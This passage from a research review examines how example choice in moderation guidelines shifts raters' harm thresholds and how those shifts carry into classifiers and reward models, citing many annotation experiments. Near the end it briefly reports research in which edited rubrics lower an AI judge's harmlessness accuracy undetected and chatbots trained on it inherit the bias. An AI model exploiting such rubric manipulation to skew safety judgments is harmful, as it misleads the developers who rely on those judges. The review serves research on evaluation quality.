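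The change in rank order is harder to explain by rater strictness, because a uniformly stricter group tends to give every essay lower marks but keep the order the same. An anchor paper that changes the ranking must affect some essays more than others, perhaps because it draws attention to vocabulary and away from structure. The A term above moves all the essays in the same direction, so to represent an uneven effect the model would need a separate anchor effect for different essays or kinds of essay. Some reordering also happens by chance whenever two groups score the same work, so the fair comparison is with the disagreement between two groups who had the same anchor papers.

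Anchor papers may also move the boundary between two scores without moving the others. A generous example of a 4 might encourage scorers to give 4s where they used to give 3s, without changing the line between 1 and 2. *Rater misbehavior*, a guide from the Rasch software maker Winsteps, suggests fitting a separate rating scale for each rater to find those who avoid extreme scores. Fitting separate steps (Fₖ) for each set of anchor papers would show which boundary had moved, though the groups would still have to be comparable.

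The model can't detect the effect of examples that every scorer has seen. If the anchor papers make all the scorers one unit stricter, there is no unaffected scorer to compare them with. Analysts usually fix the average severity at zero, so the lower marks would look like weaker student performance. In moderation, the same analysis would make it look as though users had started writing milder posts. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, notes that comparing raters with each other gives only indirect evidence of how good their ratings are, while comparing them with an expert gives direct evidence.

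Raczynski is also wary of using the model to correct individual scores. A scorer who is strict on average may still have judged a particular essay correctly, and adding marks to compensate would make that score wrong. A more cautious approach is to use the estimates to choose which scores experts should review, especially those near an important cutoff.

### Examples that make raters more accurate

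A large body of research shows that examples can improve ratings, although so far they have looked like a hazard. Most of this research concerns frame-of-reference training, which uses examples to teach raters a shared standard. Hoffman and colleagues describe a typical session. A trainer reads out the definition of each dimension and discusses behaviour that illustrates different levels of performance. The trainees then watch and rate a practice video, write their ratings on a board and discuss them. The trainer explains what the right score was and why.

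*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt) combined the results of earlier studies on frame-of-reference training and three other kinds of rater training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy. It was among the largest when they measured whether a rater's scores rose and fell with the experts' scores, which is similar to measuring sensitivity.

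Frame-of-reference training doesn't always show a benefit. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a randomised trial in which 47 surgeons assessed trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training made no significant difference, although with so few surgeons the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Because the training combines several things, its success can't be credited to examples alone. *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the components separately, found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, especially with feedback. The content of the training brought raters into closer agreement but did not make them more accurate, so high agreement among raters may not mean that a guideline is improving their accuracy. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay scorers either to discuss the training essays in a group or to work through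 them at their own pace, and found the two methods equally effective, which suggests that practice may not require a classroom.

Hoffman and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the examples. They randomly assigned 151 students to three groups and had them watch and rate two managers on video. All three groups had definitions and a checklist of behaviours. One group's form also had examples of effective and ineffective performance, and another group had frame-of-reference training but no such examples on its form. The researchers compared the students' ratings with scores that three trained assessors had agreed on.

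| | Definitions only | Examples on the form | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the experts' overall level (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Match with the experts' pattern of scores (higher is better) | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.92 |

The second measure is based on a correlation but has a value above 1, which a plain correlation can't have, so the researchers presumably used the standard Fisher transformation. Converted back, the correlations are about 0.55, 0.77 and 0.73. The examples improved the match by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a few lines of text. Across all accuracy measures combined, examples explained about as much variation (18%) as training did (19%).

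The effect on the overall level of ratings is less certain. Hoffman and colleagues report that the examples brought ratings significantly closer to the experts' level, but with about 50 people in each group, a fall from 0.71 to 0.63 could easily be chance. The fall to 0.56 with training is more convincing. If the same holds for content, worked examples alone might help raters tell worse posts from milder ones, but raters might also need practice with feedback to reliably set their threshold where the policy's author wants it.

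The same researchers added definitions and examples to a form that managers' colleagues used to evaluate them. Raters using the new form distinguished better between skills, and the average correlation between the underlying dimensions fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Most average scores were also slightly lower. But colleagues rated 131 managers on the old form in 2004 and 2005 and a different 190 on the new form between 2006 and 2008, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these changes.

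These results don't contradict Murphy and Constans, who deliberately chose misleading examples. Their behaviourally anchored scale also tied each example to a particular score, whereas Hoffman and colleagues labelled theirs only as effective or ineffective, partly to stop raters from searching for a matching anchor. A guideline writer could likewise mark the post about parasites as harmful without giving it a 9 out of 10.

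### Judging with the post on the screen

A supervisor writing an annual appraisal has to remember a year of someone's work, and the people in Murphy and Constans's experiment had to remember a lecture. A moderator can usually reread the post, so if the bias came only from recall, we should expect little of it in judgments of a two-line comment.

Frame-of-reference training is also likely to help less with short posts, because it works partly by helping raters remember what they observed, and a rater with a short post in front of her has little need to remember it. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, expected trained raters to recall more of a person's behaviour because they had learned a shared set of categories for it, and found that they also rated more accurately. In *Frame of reference rater training issues*, trained raters recalled more behaviours, though their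 recall was not necessarily of better quality.

Some moderation depends on memory. A rater may have to go through a two-hour livestream, a long conversation with a chatbot, or months of messages from one user to another piece by piece, and then give a single verdict on the whole. If the guideline's harassment example quotes one cruel remark, and a similar remark appears once among 200 friendly messages, she may remember that remark best.

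Matching can mislead raters even about short texts. Someone on the forum might write four paragraphs defending state pensions and quote another user's claim that pensioners are parasites to condemn it. The guideline's example of a harmful post also uses the word "parasites". A rater who scans for a match will find one and may remove the post, just as a rater with the lecture form could find an accurate description of the lecturer's worst minute. Adding an example of an allowed post that quotes an insult to criticise it may fix this.

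The essay study is the best reason to think that examples matter even when raters don't have to rely on memory. Essay scorers can reread the text, yet their scores and rankings still differed with the anchor papers. Essays get graded scores, whereas many moderators can only keep or remove a post. A small shift in perceived severity therefore won't change the decision for most posts, but it can reverse it for posts near the threshold for removal.

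The evidence on training carries over only to prescriptive labelling, because in all these experiments "accurate" means close to the experts' scores. A moderation team's experts may have learned the policy from the same examples as the raters. If those examples have made the experts too lenient, frame-of-reference training will teach the raters to be equally lenient, and their scores will appear more accurate. An audit therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on the examples (see "Choosing examples and measuring their effect").

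## Experiments with examples in annotation instructions

Essay scorers can usually put questions to a trainer in the room, but many labels for harmful content come from crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online and may never speak to the person or company that posted the task. They have to use the instructions to work out what that person or company wants, so any examples there could matter a great deal.

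Researchers have tested the effect of examples by adding them to instructions or changing existing ones, but mostly with workers who judged pictures, headlines or web addresses. In experiments on hate speech, researchers have instead changed a definition or the information about a post's author.

### Examples and agreement

Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, analysed 27 million small tasks that over 70,000 workers completed on a commercial marketplace between 2012 and 2016. They had the workers' answers but not the correct ones, so they measured disagreement as the share of worker pairs who gave different answers to the same item. Median disagreement was 0.128 for tasks without examples and 0.101 for tasks with them.

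The examples may not have caused this difference. Only 76 of about 2,300 distinct tasks displayed an example prominently, and the requesters who wrote those examples may have been more careful in other ways. Disagreement was also lower in tasks with more words on the page (0.108, against 0.147 for shorter ones), and lower still in tasks with many items to label (0.086, against 0.169 for those with few). Tasks with examples may also have attracted different workers, since workers typically started them after about 23 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for tasks without examples.

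Even if the examples reduced disagreement, workers may have agreed on the wrong standard. After the post about parasites, 30 of 100 raters flagged the forum's email joke, which gives a disagreement of 0.42 by the measure Jain and colleagues used. After the post about voting, 55 flagged it, which gives 0.50. A guideline writer who chose between the two examples by agreement alone would pick the post about parasites, which is the worse choice if the policy's author wants the joke removed.

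### Adding examples to a fixed task

A controlled experiment can rule out differences between requesters. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) wrote eight versions of a single task, in which workers extracted information from a picture and entered a shortened web address. One version ignored seven common recommendations for writing instructions, and each of the others followed only one. Fifteen workers did each version. Accuracy was 20 percentage points higher in the version with examples than in the one that followed no recommendations, but this difference was not statistically significant, because with so few workers it had to exceed 32 points.

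Wu and Quinn still advise requesters to give concrete examples, partly because the version with examples did significantly better than one of the other versions. Later researchers have cited the paper as evidence that examples help, but the evidence is weak and concerns a different use of examples. Many workers had forgotten to shorten the address, and an example reminded them what a finished answer looked like. A worked example in a rating guideline has to show where a category ends, which is harder.

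In *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching*, Lurie, Li and colleagues (2020) tested how examples affect claim matching, in which workers decide whether an existing fact-check is relevant to a news article so that a platform can show the two together. They randomly assigned 204 workers to three groups and gave them all the same eight pairs of headlines and fact-checks about US immigration. Every worker read the standard instructions and passed a comprehension check. One group also saw written examples, and another saw the examples with an infographic.

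| | No examples | Examples | Examples and infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 69 | 70 | 65 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 4.72 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Confidence (five-point scale) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The examples alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and the gain with the infographic was borderline. Agreement was lower in both groups that saw examples, the opposite of the pattern on the commercial marketplace.

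With written examples, accuracy rose on three of the eight pairs and fell on five. The largest rise, from 37% to 66%, is very unlikely to be chance with about 70 workers in each group. The largest fall, from 91% to 84%, could easily be chance, though accuracy on that pair was lower still (76%) in the group with the infographic. The average score changed little, even though the examples reversed the majority's answer on one pair.

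That pair was apparently a headline about immigration agents arresting a Tennessee man with past convictions and a fact-check about an agent who gave up trying to arrest a Tennessee man. A worker could reasonably take these for two unrelated stories, but the researchers had judged the fact-check relevant. Three of them had discussed all eight pairs at length and settled disagreements by majority vote, so "correct" means what most of the three thought. The examples probably showed workers how broadly the researchers understood "relevant".

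The same two pairs help explain how agreement could fall while accuracy rose slightly. When accuracy on a pair goes from 37% to 66%, many workers change sides, but the chance that two of them disagree hardly moves, from 47% to 45%. When accuracy falls from 91% to 84%, that chance rises from 16% to 27%. Agreement therefore drops noticeably when a few workers leave a near-unanimous majority, but barely changes when a minority becomes the majority.

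### Does confidence rise?

Written examples raised confidence by about 0.9 points, the clearest effect in the experiment. Lurie and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that people who have learned a little about a subject are often overconfident. If the same happens in moderation, it could be a problem for teams that pass doubtful posts to a senior reviewer, because more confident moderators would pass on fewer posts while making about as many mistakes as before.

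The average of 1.4 without examples is odd, however. It means that most answers were at the very bottom of the scale, even though these workers had just passed a comprehension check and about nine in ten of them were right on some pairs. The survey offered options from "Extremely confident" to "Not confident at all". If the software numbered them in that order, higher numbers mean less confidence, and the examples made workers less sure of their answers.

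The researchers read the scale the other way, by which workers who saw the infographic were more confident about the pairs they more often got wrong (a correlation of −0.71 across the eight pairs). That is possible, but the result would be less surprising if the scale were reversed. I would not rely heavily on it until somebody replicates it.

### One question with two opposite meanings

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) comes closer to testing the choice of examples. It proposes a three-step procedure called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL. Workers first search for items that the instructions leave unclear. The requester then labels some of these items and adds them to the instructions as examples. Finally, other workers label the data using the revised instructions.

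In a pilot for the question "Is there a dog in this image?", one worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog". The researchers had thought the term meant only children's toys, and learned that it also covers small breeds. They then used the question "Is there a toy dog in this image?" with opposite correct answers for different groups of workers. For one group, the right answer was yes for small breeds and no for children's toys, and for another it was the reverse. Because the question was worded the same way for both, the examples had to convey which meaning the requester intended.

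They did the same with "dog" and "fake dog", which made six tasks in all. Each task used the same 40 images, and nine workers judged each image. Some workers saw no examples, and some saw randomly chosen ones. Others saw ambiguous images with their correct labels, which are in effect boundary examples. Others saw the names of the ambiguous concepts, such as "inanimate objects", and some saw both the images and the names. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

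| Question and what counts as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Named concepts | Images and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues, objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
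| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

A few examples were enough to make workers read "toy dog" in nearly opposite ways. Without examples, they evidently took it to mean a children's toy. Using ambiguous images as examples raised accuracy on the small-breed meaning from 69% to 89%, while accuracy on the children's-toy meaning stayed above 90%.

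The researchers had two different rules in mind and chose examples to fit each, so this was not quite an example-swap experiment, in which both sets would be equally valid statements of one rule. By the four-premise argument, the difference in labels is not bias, because the researchers decided on it. But the experiment does show how much examples can determine labels when a rule's wording leaves the answer open. A requester who had chosen the wrong set by accident would have got equally consistent labels for the wrong meaning.

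Ambiguous images worked better than random ones as examples on five of the six tasks. The advantage was 9.5 to 23 points on the three tasks that workers found hardest without examples, but no more than 5 points on the other three. Boundary examples seem most useful where the requester's meaning differs from the one workers would assume. Small differences in the table mean little because there were only nine workers per image.

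Named concepts did better than images on all six tasks, by 1 to 10.5 points. A picture of a dog statue marked "no" could exclude statues, or everything that isn't alive, and the worker has to guess which. The name removes the guesswork but also turns the example into a short rule. For the forum, the equivalent would be replacing the post about voting with the line "claims that older people are incompetent: harmful". This result supports giving a reason with each example, though adding images to the names lowered accuracy on four of the tasks.

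### When random examples confirm the wrong line

Random examples made the labels less accurate on one task, in which wolves and foxes counted as dogs. A requester might use this definition to train a system to avoid animals, but few workers would expect it. Without examples, 37% of answers about these animals were correct. With random examples, 15% were correct, perhaps because none of them challenged the ordinary meaning of "dog". Accuracy was 44% with ambiguous images and 74% with named concepts.

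Random examples led workers to agree more often, but on the wrong answer, so they would have looked like an improvement to anyone who measured only agreement. If the images of wolves and foxes were about equally difficult, two workers would disagree about 47% of the time without examples and 25% with random ones. Across all the ambiguous images in this task and the one about animals that resemble dogs, accuracy with random examples was about 42%, and Pradhan and colleagues report that a majority vote of nine workers gave the wrong answer.

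Similarly, if the only harmful examples in a harassment guideline are threats of violence, raters may agree with each other more but define harassment too narrowly.

Some evidence suggests that boundary examples also help with cases they don't show. Accuracy at rejecting stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100% when workers saw a robot dog marked "no". But every figure for stuffed toys is a multiple of one ninth, so the result may rest on nine workers judging one image. Accuracy on a mixed group of ambiguous images that the examples did not cover fell from 89% without examples to 76% with ambiguous examples, possibly because workers extended the examples too far.

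Requesters can't find all the unclear cases by asking workers what confuses them. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a tool in which workers report whether an item has one correct answer or several. On some items, workers each reported that there was only one correct answer but disagreed about what it was.

Examples carry another risk when workers write material instead of judging it, because they can become templates. Bagrow (2018), in *Crowd ideation of supervised learning problems*, asked workers to invent survey questions and deliberately showed them no examples, to avoid steering them towards similar questions. (Patterns that workers copied from instructions into datasets come up in "How a shifted line passes from labels to trained classifiers and reward models".)

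### Giving raters a definition of hate speech

The closest experiments in research on harmful content vary parts of the instructions other than the examples. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. They showed 25 randomly chosen participants Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and showed the other 31 no definition. All participants said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6.

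| | With definition | Without definition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The definition nearly doubled the share of tweets that people wanted to ban but had almost no effect on how offensive they found the tweets, which suggests that it lowered their threshold for banning. The two groups also ranked the tweets in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.895 between the shares of each group that called a tweet hate speech.

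People who saw the definition gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and banning in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. They may also have read the two questions as one, because Twitter's definition was a prohibition ("You may not promote violence against..."), so any tweet that met it was already forbidden.

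The wording of an example's label could have a similar effect. Raters can learn from an example marked "remove" what to do with similar posts, but one marked "hateful" doesn't show whether a hateful post should come down. If a team uses the same examples to collect both kinds of judgment, raters may stop distinguishing whether a post is hateful from whether it should be removed.

The definition seems to have changed people's decisions, but it did not consistently improve agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the questions and groups. Even six researchers who knew the usual definitions had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets. Röttger and colleagues similarly found later that a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions.

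### Telling raters about dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) changed what raters knew about each tweet. They had found that workers on two widely used datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. Some words that sound insulting to outsiders are ordinary or friendly in that dialect, and a worker who sees only the text may not realise that the writer is using the dialect.

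Three groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets under different instructions, with five ratings per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. All three groups answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

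For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of workers answered that the tweet could offend someone when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw its dialect and 30.1% when they saw the prompt about race. Workers could also answer "maybe." Only the prompt about race significantly changed whether workers said the tweet offended them personally, lowering "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

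These are large changes for a little extra text, but they could reflect either workers' sensitivity or their threshold for calling a tweet offensive. Learning that a word is friendly in the author's dialect can help a worker distinguish a greeting from an insult. But a worker who is worried about appearing prejudiced may become more reluctant to call anything by a Black author offensive, including real abuse. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this motive could have influenced the answers, and three-quarters of their workers described themselves as white. The two explanations can't be separated without correct labels for the tweets.

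A guideline could include a worked example of a friendly greeting in African American English, marked as allowed, with a note about the dialect. This would probably help raters judge similar greetings, but it is unknown whether it would also make them too lenient towards insults in the dialect. A matched example of a real insult, marked as harmful, might prevent that.

### The missing experiment

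*ModelCitizens* (2025) describes 40,000 toxicity ratings from 828 US workers, half from members of the group that a post was about and half from outsiders. Workers rated each post first without added context and then with it, so that the context would not influence their first rating. The design compares groups of raters and amounts of context, but not sets of guideline examples.

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to isolate the effect of the choice of examples in a guideline for rating toxic or unsafe content. The missing experiment would swap the examples in such a guideline and check the raters' labels against answers the policy's author wrote beforehand.

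## How a shifted line passes from labels to trained classifiers and reward models

If the choice of examples shifts raters' threshold, a model trained on their labels should learn the shifted threshold, because the labels are its main evidence of the policy's threshold. No published experiment seems to have traced such a shift through to a trained model, but the mechanism is simple enough to derive, and researchers have tested parts of it by changing other features of the labelling task.

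### From the raters' threshold to the classifier's

Suppose posts have a severity s between 0 and 10, and a rater labels a post harmful with probability

P(harmful) = Φ((s − t)/σ)

where Φ is again the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value, t is the raters' threshold, and σ measures how much their impressions of the same post vary. At s = t, half the labels are "harmful".

Impressions vary a lot near the line. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a repeat annotation reversed the yes-or-no label for 27.5% of a set of deliberately borderline chatbot prompts. The formula gives almost the same disagreement, 27%, for items one σ from the threshold.

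Developers usually train a classifier by minimising log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If a share q of the labels at some severity are "harmful" and the classifier outputs the probability p, its average loss there is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. A well-fitted classifier therefore reproduces the share of harmful labels at each severity, Φ((s − t)/σ), and its output reaches 50% at s = t. If new examples move the raters' threshold from 5 to 6, the classifier's 50% point also moves from 5 to 6. Training reproduces the raters' threshold whether the policy's author intended it or the examples produced it by accident.

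Collecting more labels doesn't correct a shifted line. If σ is 1 and severities are evenly spread, the standard error of the estimated threshold is about 2.35/√n for n independent labels, or 0.07 for 1,000 labels and 0.007 for 100,000. If the guideline's author meant the threshold to be 5 and the raters use 6, more labels only make the estimate of 6 more precise.

*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a problem of this kind in a Turkish hate speech dataset. Three annotators labelled each text in the first round, and many texts that mocked or swore at targeted groups were labelled neutral. Three more annotators using the same guideline would probably have made the same mistakes, so the researchers wrote a fuller guideline, with many examples of edge cases, for a second round. They were happier with the new labels, but the improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone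 because the whole guideline had changed.

### Why the usual test misses the shift

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled items kept out of training. The same raters usually label these items using the same guideline, so the test labels contain the same shift.

Suppose the forum's author wants to remove everything above severity 5. Raters who see the post about voting have a threshold of 5, and those who see the post about parasites have a threshold of 6. A developer trains one classifier on each group's labels, and each classifier flags the posts to which it gives a probability above 50%. With σ = 1 and evenly spread severities, the classifiers agree with three sets of test labels this often:

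| Source of the test labels | Classifier with its line at 5 | Classifier with its line at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw the voting post | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| Raters who saw the parasites post | 88.3% | 92.0% |
| The policy's author | 100% | 90% |

Someone who used the parasites post throughout would measure 92% accuracy, the same as a colleague who used the voting post. But the classifier trained on labels made with the parasites post leaves up every post between 5 and 6, a fifth of what the author wanted to remove. The 8% error comes from the raters' inconsistency, not from the shift.

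Testing on the other group's labels lowers accuracy by less than four points, but it changes the balance between types of error much more. On its own group's labels, the lenient classifier misses harmful content in 4% of all posts and raises false alarms on another 4%. On the other group's labels, it misses harmful content in 10.8% of all posts and raises false alarms on 0.8%.

Real classifiers show a similar imbalance when tested against platforms' policies. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), safety classifiers had an average precision of 0.701 on social media content, so about 70% of what they flagged broke the rules. Their recall was only 0.479, so they missed more than half of the violations. A line too lenient for those policies would produce this pattern, but so would a failure to detect whole categories of violations. On Instagram's rules, the classifiers did far better on hate speech than on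 identity misrepresentation, which suggests gaps in coverage explain part of the imbalance.

Some measures can't reveal a shifted threshold. ROC-AUC, a common one, is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The two forum classifiers put all posts in the same order, so they would get the same ROC-AUC as each other on any test set, whoever labelled it.

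In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) trained models on labels from one instruction and tested them on labels from another. They gave 2,000 items in each of four settings, including online forum comments, to two groups of 20 labellers per item. One group said whether each of three features, such as obscene language, was present. The other said whether the item broke a rule that banned those features. Logically, the two tasks should identify the same violations, but the answers about features implied more, by less than 8 percentage points for comments and by 15 to 20 for school meals and pets.

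Models trained on the answers about features then flagged too many items compared with direct judgments of whether the items broke the rule. Across the settings, accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data. The evidence is weaker for comments, where results varied a lot between training runs. The experiment changed the question rather than the examples, but as the derivation predicts, an instruction that made labellers stricter also made the models trained on their answers stricter.

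### The same tweets under five layouts

In their experiment with five screen layouts, Kern and colleagues also trained separate models on the labels from each layout. The 917 annotators had labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with three annotations per tweet in each layout. The last column of the table gives the hate speech models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on other tweets) when tested on labels from all five layouts together.

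| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 0.696 |

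The models were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers trained them on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750, keeping all three annotations for each tweet instead of taking a majority vote. They repeated each training run ten times, so the differences can't be due to a single lucky run.

The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for the hate speech predictions of any two models, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 for the most common labels under any two layouts. Training seems to have averaged out much of the annotators' inconsistency, as the derivation predicts, though the models' shared starting point may also have made them more alike.

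The derivation also predicts that each model should do best on test labels from its own layout, but the researchers found no such advantage. Random variation could easily hide it, because the predicted advantage is small. The largest gap in flag rates was 6.7 points, which in the forum example corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.67. A shift of that size would give a model an advantage of less than two points on its own group's labels, and less than one point if σ were 3.

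Still, given this result, the study is not clear evidence that a threshold passes from annotators to models. The layouts may have changed how careful the annotators were as well as how strict. Kern and colleagues suspect that annotators who went through the same 50 tweets twice got tired or bored.

Every group read the same tutorial. All three of its first examples of hate speech contained slurs, and it then showed a tweet that used a hateful term to make an anti-racist point and was not hate speech. If these examples taught annotators a particular threshold, all five groups learned it. The study therefore shows that details of the labelling task can affect trained models, but it does not measure the effect of the choice of examples. (A 2026 repeat with language models as the annotators, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, belongs with the evidence on AI judges.)

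### When workers copy the examples

Examples can also affect which items a dataset contains. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks. Crowd workers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's instruction examples shared a word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the collected data. For questions about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

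To test whether the pattern was simply the natural way to ask such questions, the researchers asked ten people to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions with examples and 38% without. For the other benchmark, the main pattern appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The sample was small, but the drops were large, so the examples probably caused much of the repetition.

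Parmar and colleagues then tested language models on questions with and without the patterns. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the six benchmarks where they tested both sizes of the T5 model.

| Model and training data | Questions with the pattern | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5, patterned questions only | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Smaller T5, all questions | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| Larger T5, patterned questions only | 54.5 | 50.0 |
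| Larger T5, all questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Some of the gap may be due to questions without the pattern being harder. But the gap shrank when the training data included both kinds of question, so the narrow data probably caused some of it. BART, another model of the period, had wider gaps, and its larger version did not do much better than its smaller one. The test sets also contained the patterns about as often as the training sets did, so overall scores made the models look more capable than they were.

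The workers in this research wrote items rather than judging them, so the results don't show that examples change where raters draw the line on harm. The results are more relevant to safety teams that pay people to write harmful requests for training a classifier. If every example in the instructions is about weapons, the writers may produce few requests about fraud, and a test set from the same writers would not reveal the gap.

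### Reward models

Developers often train a reward model on preferences, for which raters see two chatbot answers and choose the better one. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) extends to careless annotators. In its basic form, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

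where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If raters simply choose the less severe answer, a shifted threshold has no effect, because it applies to both answers and cancels out.

The threshold matters when raters weigh harm against helpfulness. Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer the more helpful answer unless it is harmful, and a rater compares a refusal with a helpful answer of severity 5.5. She chooses the refusal if she judges the answer harmful, which has a probability of 69% when the threshold t is 5 and 31% when it is 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the refusal's reward is then higher than the answer's by ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8, when t = 5, and lower by the same amount when t = 6.

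A chatbot trained to earn high rewards would therefore learn to refuse under one guideline and comply under the other. The rewards for refusing and complying are equal at s = t, so the reward model has learned the raters' line even though nobody labelled anything "harmful". As with a classifier, testing the reward model on more preferences from the same raters would not reveal the shift.

With severity scores, the effect depends on which scores move. Human reviewers in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rated answers as unsafe (0), borderline unsafe (1), borderline safe (2) or safe (3). They were evaluating chatbots, but a developer could also train a reward model to predict such scores. If the guideline's examples lowered every score by half a point, the model would still rank answers in the same order, and the shift would matter only if the developer used a fixed cut-off, such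 as rejecting everything below 2. If the examples moved only the line between the two borderline categories, they would change the difference in reward between answers near that line and clearly safe ones. This would change how much helpfulness a chatbot would give up for safety.

A shift in the ratings can also affect the scores of answers that no rater has seen. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that a reward model scores any output from a comparatively small amount of human feedback.

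Better guidance for raters can improve a reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotations raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines and other information about the task, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other AI models. But these scores measure how often a model picks the better answer, so they don't show where it draws the line between acceptable and harmful content.

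Ordinary reward models store the line in their parameters. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, explain that changing the policy then requires new annotations, a retrained reward model and another round of chatbot training. Their reward model instead takes the guideline as an input and learns from stricter and more lenient versions of it. A more lenient version did not always make a classifier flag less, so the researchers kept only pairs that passed a statistical test of their order. Even then, a manual check of 100 pairs agreed with the intended order only 85% of the time.

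A small edit to the written criteria given to a model can strongly change its judgments. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), changing one criterion in a reward model's rubric shifted its preferences on 398 pairs of answers by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% preference to 99%. Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) that rubric edits could reduce an AI judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% in a new domain without lowering its benchmark score, and that chatbots trained on the judge's preferences picked up the bias.

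### Where the simple account breaks down

The derivation assumes that developers train on individual labels, that all raters share one threshold, and that the model learns only from their labels. Many developers instead combine several labels for each item before training.

Under a majority vote, a post of severity t still has a 50% chance of being flagged, but the labels look more certain. For a post of severity 5.5, the chance of a flag under the two thresholds is 69% and 31% with a single rater, and 89% and 11% with a majority of nine. Voting therefore makes the examples' effect on posts between the thresholds much larger. Other voting rules move the line. With three raters and t = 5, it falls to about 4.2 if one flag is enough and rises to 5.8 if all three must agree.

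Cheng, Asi and Duchi prove a more general version of this result in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022). In their model, a classifier trained on majority votes finds the right boundary but is overconfident, and adding voters makes it more so. Their proof assumes that all raters share a boundary, which may not hold if only some respond to the examples. For example, if 60% of raters keep a threshold of 5 and the other 40% move to 8, a classifier trained on all their labels puts its line at about 5.9.

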